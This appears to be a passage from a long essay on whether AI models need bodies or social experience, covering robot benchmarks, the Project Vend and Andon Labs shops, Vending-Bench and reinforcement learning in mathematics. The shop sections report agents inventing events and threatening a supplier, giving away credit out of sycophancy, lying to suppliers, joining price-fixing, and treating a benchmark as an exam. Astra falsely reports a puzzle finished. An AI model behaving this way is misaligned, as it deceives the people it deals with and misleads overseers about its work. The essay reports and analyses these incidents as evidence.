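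The evidence from π0.7 is less direct, because Ai and colleagues did not remove the web data and measure how much worse the robot performed. They tested the robot with and without pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which were drawn by an image generator pretrained on web images and video. The pictures helped the robot follow oddly worded requests, such as to pick up something one would use to eat soup. The company ran the tests itself, and the researchers concede that with so much training data it is hard to say how new any instruction was.

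New movements came from recordings of other robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms for which it had no laundry recordings, and it matched the first attempts of expert human operators controlling the same arms remotely. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its own VLA, reports that one model controls three kinds of robot, including a humanoid, without further training for any of them. In both cases skills transferred from one robot body to another, so the results don't weaken the claim that text leaves out how to move.

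### Butter-Bench and the robot dog

Another kind of test has a general-purpose language model control a robot. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had models use a wheeled robot, about as complex as a robot vacuum cleaner, to deliver butter in an office. The robot had no arms, and its software handled steering and obstacle avoidance, so the test measured the model's decisions rather than its dexterity. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the building controlled the same robot with the same tools.

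| Task | Best of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

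Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score of the models, 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had trouble with social cues and spatial reasoning. Grok 4 said the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while trying to look at a bag, turned too far back, and said it was lost. Sharrock and colleagues think its 60% score for route planning overstates its ability, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and sometimes drifted around a corner by luck.

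Google's Gemini ER 1.5, tuned for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems like weak evidence against the idea that physical experience is what AI models are missing. Each model made only 30 attempts, so the gap is four successes, and Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model. All six models are also more than a year old.

Anthropic has repeated its robotics test with newer models. In the first *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no expertise in robotics tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The four who could use Claude took about half as long as the other four on the tasks both teams completed. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball autonomously. Without human help, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot.

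Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks to do alone. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team. But it still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly toward home, without the quick corrections that people make with a hand controller. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the hardware was good enough. There were only three trials, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but Claude's success at writing the robot's software and its failure to fetch the ball fit Moravec's observation well.

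### How much depends on the controls

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested language models from several companies with simulated robot arms, robot dogs and a humanoid, and varied how the models controlled them. A model could set the forces in the joints, send movement commands to a robot's hand, write a control program, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or supervise a ready-made controller.

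When the models chose each movement of a robot arm's hand, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. All the models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed every movement. But every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models overruled good proposals. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct never finished alone but that the strongest models sometimes completed when supervising it.

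The humanoid was harder still, and no model got it up from the floor, even by writing a program for it. Language models are also much too slow to control the joints of a legged robot, which needs about 83 commands a second. Those tested produced one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands to give the models a chance.

Small aids helped the models more than distance maps laid over the camera image, which made little difference. A pointer that identified the object it was on and gave the object's distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten of the kitchen tasks. A compass helped every model that steered the robot dog. The models apparently saw the scene but often lost track of where they were in it, much as the Manhattan taxi network contained an accurate map but lost track of the taxi's position.

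Newer models get more information from images than older ones. When the researchers replaced the camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models, which had trouble reading fine detail from a picture, improved, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out, which slightly supports the claim that text omits things.

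### GPT-6 Astra in a body

In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, by a group that calls itself the Joint Research Team, reported much better results. The researchers tested OpenAI's Astra, without changing its weights, on twelve sets of simulated tasks for arms, hands, humanoids and mobile robots. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on several of them, including versions of the kitchen benchmark on which Mythos Preview had scored 5.5%.

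That comparison unfairly favors Astra in two ways. Where a benchmark supplied recorded demonstrations, Astra studied them beforehand and wrote notes, reference movements and small programs for its own use. On most benchmarks, the researchers also let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, a set of difficult two-handed tasks, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again.

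The team also measured Astra's contribution on RoboDojo by combining it with π0.5.

| Who controls the robot | Success | Tokens used by Astra (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 moves unsupervised | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
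| Astra checks π0.5's movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

π0.5 had trained on RoboDojo's own recordings, and a general-purpose model with no demonstrations still beat it. This is better evidence than RT-2's that learning from the web can carry over to physical tasks, though outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's training data included robots. The table also shows the limits of planning from above. When Astra only set goals, as SayCan's language model had done, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. It had to inspect the movements themselves.

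Astra then controlled eight real robots, without demonstrations or training for any of them. People supplied written information about each machine, and an operator held an emergency stop. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. One robot folded cloth in two of four attempts. Across three robots, Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. A wheeled robot completed 9 of 23 searches. With one pair of many-jointed hands, Astra failed to grasp anything in three attempts. After a person wrote ready-made grasps for it, it succeeded in three out of three.

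One of Astra's successes is hard to explain as copying. Astra was using a two-armed robot to put a flower in a vase, and the hand holding the flower blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera had a view into the vase, then inserted the flower. Recordings of human operators seldom contain this trick, because the operator stands in the room and can look at the vase directly.

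All this takes a long time. On one of the kitchen benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, each attempt took almost an hour of computing and cost about a dollar. On RoboDojo's standard tasks, which allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes. A real humanoid robot needed over an hour for a single attempt at moving an object and stood still for about 90% of that time.

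### Homes and factories

The results are less encouraging for robot buyers. *Introducing PhAIL* announces a test on real hardware in which a robot arm has to handle a set number of items from a container, a job that warehouses would pay for. The testers tuned public VLAs from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA on recordings of this task and concluded that none was "close to production-ready". They add that the field has lacked independent measurements of this kind.

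Existing rankings of robot models leave a gap in the evidence. A robotics researcher's blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, compares three rankings and finds that no model leads on all of them. On one, where volunteers judge pairs of robots, some teams signed up as judges but often left evaluations unfinished. Developers themselves report the most successful results in homes. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 usually followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, and that it makes espresso and folds laundry about as well as models trained for only one of those tasks. Although the rooms were new to the model, the robots and staff in them were the company's own.

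Such results took a great deal of practice. The same blog post attributes π0.5's sustained performance to tens of thousands of hours of good robot data. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model from July 2026 with more than 100,000 hours in its title. A seventeen-year-old has been awake for about that long and, in LeCun's example, can learn to drive in twenty hours. Thousands of hours of similar grasps teach less than a childhood does, but like Waymo's millions of miles, they suggest that machines lack more than experience with a body.

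Developers can get more usable training data by including clumsy and failed attempts. Physical Intelligence does this with π0.7, labeling each attempt with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Performance fell on every task tested when the company removed either the labels or the recordings from its robots' earlier trials from the training data.

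Homes also keep changing while the robot deliberates. The Joint Research Team built a simulated flat where the clock keeps running and asked Astra to do ordinary chores without demonstrations. Astra watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the heat once the white had set, but it acted so late that the egg charred. It left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, until the sink overflowed. The team describes a handful of such episodes and gives no success rate.

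### Whether a clumsy robot shows a weak mind

The egg charred because the computer was too slow, even though Astra made the right decision. Overheated motors ended both attempts to collect flowers with one of the real robots, so those failures reflect even less on Astra's intelligence. Astra's success also depends on how it controls the robot. On RoboDojo, it succeeded in 9.7% of attempts when it had to specify the angle of each joint, and in 18.1% when it could specify the direction and distance to move the hand. People don't consciously work out the angles of their joints either, because their nervous system does it for them.

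In Butter-Bench, people used the same slow robot and the same menu of commands as the models, and they succeeded almost every time. The models' failures must therefore have come from their judgement or from how they interpreted the camera images. Berman and colleagues found a similar result with a robot dog in an office hallway. The dog's own controller did the walking, but no model could steer it once around the loop, because the models missed openings or wrongly judged that they had turned a corner.

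Astra made some errors that more speed would not fix. It saw a mug's handle overlap with a peg and concluded that the mug was hanging there. It reported that a jigsaw puzzle was finished while there were still gaps between the pieces, and its corrections pulled the pieces further apart. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes this as a general weakness in checking whether an action had its intended physical effect. An AI that ran a laboratory or planned a building site would need to be able to check this even if people did all the physical work.

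A robot's poor performance is weak evidence that the language model controlling it lacks intelligence. The evidence is stronger when the model has less of the physical work to do, but it doesn't show that the weakness is permanent. Opus 4.1 got lost beside a grocery bag in 2025, and a year later Astra moved a spare arm to get a better view. But these were different tasks and models from different companies, and nobody seems to have published a Butter-Bench score for a 2026 model.

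### Whether superintelligence needs physical skill

Superintelligence, as defined here, concerns intellectual work, so a machine that can't fold a towel might still qualify. But some intellectual work, such as designing gearboxes, may depend on a feel for physical things. That feel might include sensing when the prongs of a plug catch, as people do with plugs like the one Astra never managed to insert. Few people have ever written down what this is like.

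However, knowing how to build a skilled system may be enough. Engineers who make robots walk write or train a controller to calculate the force in each joint, rather than doing it in their heads. Language models have begun to build controllers too. In Berman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview used four hours and a graphics processor to train the most competent walking controllers of any models tested. These were modest results on simulated robots, but they show one way a machine without physical skill of its own could supply it to other machines.

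The physical world could still slow such a machine down. Anthropic wrote after the first Project Fetch that nobody knows how far the need to test on real hardware will hold back progress. Software can run a thousand experiments overnight, but experiments on robots take longer, partly because parts such as hands need time to cool. This matters more for how fast a Singularity could unfold than for whether superintelligence is possible.

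Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, go further, arguing that only success in the real world could convincingly show general intelligence. They point out that there is no agreed test for AGI, so recognizing it will depend on a consensus among experts. Machines have played superhuman chess and passed exams in many subjects without persuading those experts. A written test of common sense would persuade some, but its questions simplify the situations they describe. The remaining way to persuade experts is to build a robot that learns and performs a wide range of everyday tasks, over a long period, in places nobody has prepared for it. Children can do this, and few people doubt that they have general intelligence.

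They anticipate the objection that movement belongs to robotics, while AGI is about planning and reasoning. They reply that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that earlier AI research failed by oversimplifying in this way. They add that even an abstract planner has to know what its body can do, or it will choose a path under a ceiling that is too low.

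The second point is sound, and Astra's trouble with the refrigerator illustrates it. Astra held the door open with one arm and couldn't reach past it with the other, because it had planned for its gripper and not for the rest of its body. But the main argument is about what would convince people, and experts can be slow to accept something that is already true. The argument would also rule out a completely paralysed physicist, who can't run a household but whose general intelligence nobody doubts. A long record of original work in many fields would presumably persuade most people that a machine is generally intelligent too, even if it couldn't run a household.

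A successful household robot would not satisfy every critic either. In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model gains no understanding from moving robots "as puppets". They think meaning requires a body that shapes how the system learns from the start, a continuous history of experience, and interaction with people. Astra had none of these when it put the flower in the vase, since its weights were frozen and each attempt in the simulated tests began with no record of earlier ones. If Incao and colleagues are right, giving a language model a robot to control after it has been trained would not supply what the ceiling argument says is missing.

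## Project Vend: a language model runs a shop

Incao and colleagues require a system to deal with people, which is harder to test than its skill with a plug. Running a shop is one way to test this, because customers want good deals and the accounts record how many they got. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a language model in charge. They called the experiment Project Vend.

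### What people learn by dealing with each other

Social life is the widest of Bisk and colleagues' world scopes, and the case for its importance starts with how children learn rules. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. Many of the children objected, although the mistake did them no harm. After only a little shared play, they treated the rules as binding on others.

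The argument also applies to trust and relevance. Someone who lends money and never gets it back learns whom to trust, and someone who breaks promises finds that people stop relying on them. People who share a task also learn what is relevant to it. If two people are stocking shelves and one points at an empty box, the other can usually tell whether to fill it or throw it out. A language model's training text describes broken promises, but the model has never lost a friend or a customer by breaking one. If the argument is right, such a model will be able to state the rules of trade but will still misjudge whom to trust and when a friendly request is a bad deal.

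One reply is that text should cover norms better than it covers taste or hand movements, because so much writing shows people holding each other to account, including court reports, novels and complaints about shops. Companies also tune models on people's ratings, which are a kind of social feedback. But raters tend to reward answers they like, and they lose nothing if an answer gives away too much, so a shopkeeper trained only on such ratings would probably be too generous.

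### The shop and its keeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers on Slack, a messaging service. It could also search the web. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius was not told that they also posed as the wholesalers.

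Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic measured Claudius's success by the shop's net value. The full history of messages and sales would not fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Claudius therefore kept notes on information such as balances and expected cash flow, and had to look them up later.

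Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. Few real shops have so many customers who understand the shopkeeper's weaknesses and enjoy testing them.

### The first month

Claudius did some of the routine work well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it began taking advance orders for unusual items after a customer suggested it. Then an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop lost money over the month, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

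Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and some got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point and said it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

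On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The date, 1 April, seems to have given it a way to explain its confusion. Its notes recorded an invented meeting in which security staff said that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke.

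Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. A network trained to continue human writing can easily start writing as if it were human, so the episode is better evidence that the model had trouble keeping track of its own situation than that it lacked social experience. Newer models seem less prone to this. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the Cambridge AI ethicist Henry Shevlin describes older models as "slightly dreamy" and often unaware that they were AI, and says current ones have a good grasp of their situation.

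### Better models or better procedures

Other models were just as easy to exploit. By August 2025 Andon Labs had used six language models to run seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls all of the agents "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please, and reports that none made a meaningful profit. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then asked to pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent agreed and called it a brilliant business move.

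Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful second phase. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks in which it sold at a loss became rare.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together and kept adjusting them, so nobody can say how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them for a new product, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates more realistic. The inventory list now showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also keep records on customers, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic compares such procedures to the checklists of a human office, which preserve lessons that individual employees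 forget.

Adding a boss helped less. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Claudius reported to it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic says the agents shared weaknesses because they were the same model, and a supervisor does little good if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it supervises.

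Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this and, after more persuasion, announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the company. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. That last mistake is weak evidence, since most human shopkeepers wouldn't know the law either.

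Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Unlike the reporters, Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals by the second phase, and the company admits that this helped the results.

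### Larger shops

Andon Labs then went from selling out of refrigerators to running a retail store. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop for which the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company put Luna, an agent that ran on a Claude model, in charge and gave it $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it didn't tell applicants up front that their boss would be an AI. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got an employee to come in at the last minute.

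In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. To an outside observer, this kind of forgetting looks much like leniency.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats a September report that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might have lost money too, because the rent alone would use up Luna's budget in little more than a year. The founders had never expected a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported better results for a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, but it appeared in the café's first weeks, when curiosity about an AI manager can bring in customers by itself.

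### Vending-Bench

Real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, swap the goods or go out of business. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

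Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026 Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000. By September Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. A trend line through the leading models' scores rises by $822 a month. Newer models don't always do better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's score. That figure is not a record of actual human results.

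The benchmark tests social skill less than the office shop does, because its customers are simulated. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. Simulated customers can demand refunds, but they don't spend an afternoon making up an election, as happened at the office shop. The benchmark does test whether a model trusts suppliers too readily. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 trusted them too much and paid one that had already gone out of business.

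Later models have the opposite fault. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused to give customers refunds. In a version of the test where models compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always refused.

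Some of this behaviour may depend on the model knowing that the people it deals with aren't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled a paper describing how the benchmark calculates sales. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Too much suspicion can lose money, just as too much trust can. The behaviour of a model that thinks its customers are fictional is also little evidence of how it would treat real ones.

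### A library or an apprentice

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model might know so much about shops and run one badly. It groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. A market price summarises the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but people don't think of the market as a mind. On this view, a language model likewise passes on and recombines what people know, and it is a mistake to treat it as a mind that learns for itself from the world.

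Claudius's first month fits this view well. It did best at tasks that many people have described, such as finding a supplier, and worst at learning from its own customers. It could explain why its discounts made no sense, but it didn't act any differently the following week.

GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fits less well with the view that language models are social technologies without minds of their own. A defender of the view could answer that Astra's weights were frozen and kept nothing of what it learned. But a model running a shop might not need lasting changes to its weights if it kept good enough notes. Even if the view is correct, it doesn't put a low limit on what such systems can do. A large company is also a social technology without a mind of its own, and it can design an aircraft that no single employee could.

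### Persuasive and easily fooled

Language models can deal with people effectively, despite the losses in the office shop. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more telling because people can report a change of opinion to please a researcher, but donating costs them money. Text and training can evidently teach a system what moves people, even if it has no social life of its own.

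Resisting persuasion, however, is a different task from persuading someone. A persuader has one goal and one listener, can draw on the many arguments people have written down, and can use the listener's replies to choose the next one. A shopkeeper has to judge other people's claims, often with no way to check them, and remember that a happy customer may be costing the shop money. The shop also has to resist every trick customers try, and Andon Labs saw several attempts a day at most of its machines.

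Training on ratings probably widens the gap, because learning what pleases people helps a model solicit donations but makes it harder for it to refuse customers who ask for discounts.

### Why the shop lost money

Memory explains some of the failures. Within days, Claudius dropped its plan to end its discounts. Luna forgot its own policy, and Andon Labs found that agents sometimes gave out false information because the correct facts were no longer in the context window. But memory doesn't explain the sale of $50,000 in credit, which took place within a single conversation. According to the benchmark directory Steel.dev, breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench were no more common when the context window was full, and the models had unlimited storage for notes. The models often failed to look things up or to reason well about what they found.

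Training to be agreeable explains more of the problems. Anthropic suspects that it caused many of them, and says the models behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. The best evidence is that Andon Labs could often correct an agent by reminding it of the profit goal and asking whether its plan was feasible. A reminder doesn't give a model new experience, so the model must already have known enough to see the problem. Similarly, Chlapanis and colleagues found that models rated the emotional side of words well but seldom mentioned it unprompted.

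The 2026 scores are also evidence against missing social experience being the main cause. In about a year, models went from trusting suppliers too much to lying to them, without gaining social experience in that time. Training and instructions can evidently push a model in either direction. A model can also score well without being dishonest, since Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

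The social argument still explains why the models lacked a reliable middle course between gullibility and dishonesty. Claudius let a stranger's unsupported word decide who ran the company, and later models cheated suppliers who had dealt with them honestly. Experienced traders know how far to trust a person they have just met, and most learned it from deals that went wrong. The procedures that rescued Claudius came from people with that experience. So the shop somewhat supports the premise that text leaves out part of what social life teaches, but gives little support to the claim that models can't learn it through other training.

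An experiment could separate the three causes. Developers would train four versions of the same pretrained network. The first would get the usual tuning for helpfulness. The second would learn from written examples in which raters reward polite refusals of bad deals. The third would practise trading over many weeks with people who remember how it treated them, warn each other and take their business elsewhere. The fourth would get the same amount of practice with strangers who never return. Each version would then run the same shop twice, once with its own notes and once with a system that records every dealing and automatically retrieves the relevant ones. Customers would not know which version they were dealing with, and some would be paid to cheat it.

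If memory was the problem, the version with the complete record would stop repeating mistakes but still make new ones. If agreeableness was the problem, the version trained on refusals would resist tricks from its first day. If social experience matters in its own right, only the version that traded with returning customers would resist unfamiliar tricks and still treat honest people fairly. The researchers would have to count wrongly refused refunds as well as money lost to cheats, because a shopkeeper that distrusted everyone would look successful if they counted only the losses.

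An easier test, which needs no new training, would be to show Sonnet 4 the conversation about store credit as if it came from someone else's shop and ask whether the owner should accept the deal. If it answered that the deal would ruin the shop, ignorance of business could not explain why it had accepted the same deal itself.

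## Mathematics: going beyond what people have written

Even setting aside bodies and senses, one might object that a system trained on human writing can't get beyond what humans have written. Mathematics is a good place to test this objection because a program can check every step of a proof written in the right computer language, often within a day.

### The imitation argument

A network that predicted human text perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. According to the imitation argument, a language model can therefore at best equal the people whose writing it learned from, and more text and computing power will only make it imitate them more closely.

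Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying. No current model can do this for very large numbers, but training would reward one that could. The training goal therefore doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

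In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. They trained a network to predict the moves in transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the transcripts. When they used only games by players rated up to 1,000, the network reached a rating of about 1,500.

The gain came from how the program picked its moves. The network gives each move $m$ a probability $p(m)$, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, sharpens those probabilities before the program picks one:

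$$p_\tau(m)=\frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'}p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the program copies the players and finds the best move 40% of the time. It finds that move 73% of the time at 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and almost always near 0. In effect, the program takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among different moves.

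Averaging people's choices only helps if they make different mistakes. The network trained on chess players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the games. If every player overlooks the same sacrifice, the network will probably overlook it too. So averaging can make a model better than the people it learned from, but it is unlikely to produce a proof that none of them knew how to begin.

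### The supply of human text

Another reason to expect a limit is that human text is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that if trends continued, developers would be training models on about as much text as the whole public stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date could be slightly earlier if developers "overtrained" their models, or trained them on more text than is most efficient for their size.

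That period has begun, and progress has not stalled. Leading companies don't disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any has reached the limit. Villalobos and colleagues had suggested three ways around it: training on data that models generate, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and using methods that learn more from the same data.

Models get worse when they train on mistakes in data generated by other models. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article from the Czech business outlet e15, describes verified proofs as a way to avoid this, since a checker has already rejected the faulty ones. A model can produce such proofs without new human text, though it's unclear how much they teach it beyond mathematics.

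### Practice with checkable answers

When a program can grade the results, reinforcement learning works as follows.

1. Developers give the model a problem and have it write many solutions, say 100. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A checking program gives each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right solutions become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
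4. The adjusted model writes solutions to the next problems, and the cycle repeats.

A common form of the third step is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is one of $G$ solutions, $r_i$ is its grade and $\bar r$ is the average grade. The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to make solution $y_i$ more likely.

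Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average. The chance that 100 independent tries include at least one success is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If exactly one succeeds, the average grade is 0.01, so the success gets a weight of 0.99 and each failure gets a weight of −0.01. After many rounds, the model may find that solution most of the time.

If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 100 tries will almost certainly all fail. Every grade then equals the average, so the weights don't change. The method can therefore work without a written solution, but only if the model occasionally succeeds.

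It also needs a good checker. If the answer is a number, a program can compare it with the right one, but a match doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Proofs are harder to grade. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

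Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes much of this difficulty. The author writes each step as code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. Writing proofs this way used to take people a lot of work, but language models can now do much of it.

### Whether practice adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when given hundreds, and often solved more of the problems.

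For example, suppose training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 95% on one problem but lowers it from 1% to zero on a harder one. The trained model does far better with one attempt at each problem, but with 1,000 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the easier one.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that they used after training by trial and error. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did give it new ways of reasoning. These results are awkward for people who hope that trial and error will take models beyond what they can learn by imitation.

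Others soon found exceptions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems and reported in 2025 that it solved some tasks the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found that a widely used training algorithm mostly makes already likely solutions more likely. After they gave extra reward to correct but unlikely proofs, the model proved more theorems when allowed many attempts.

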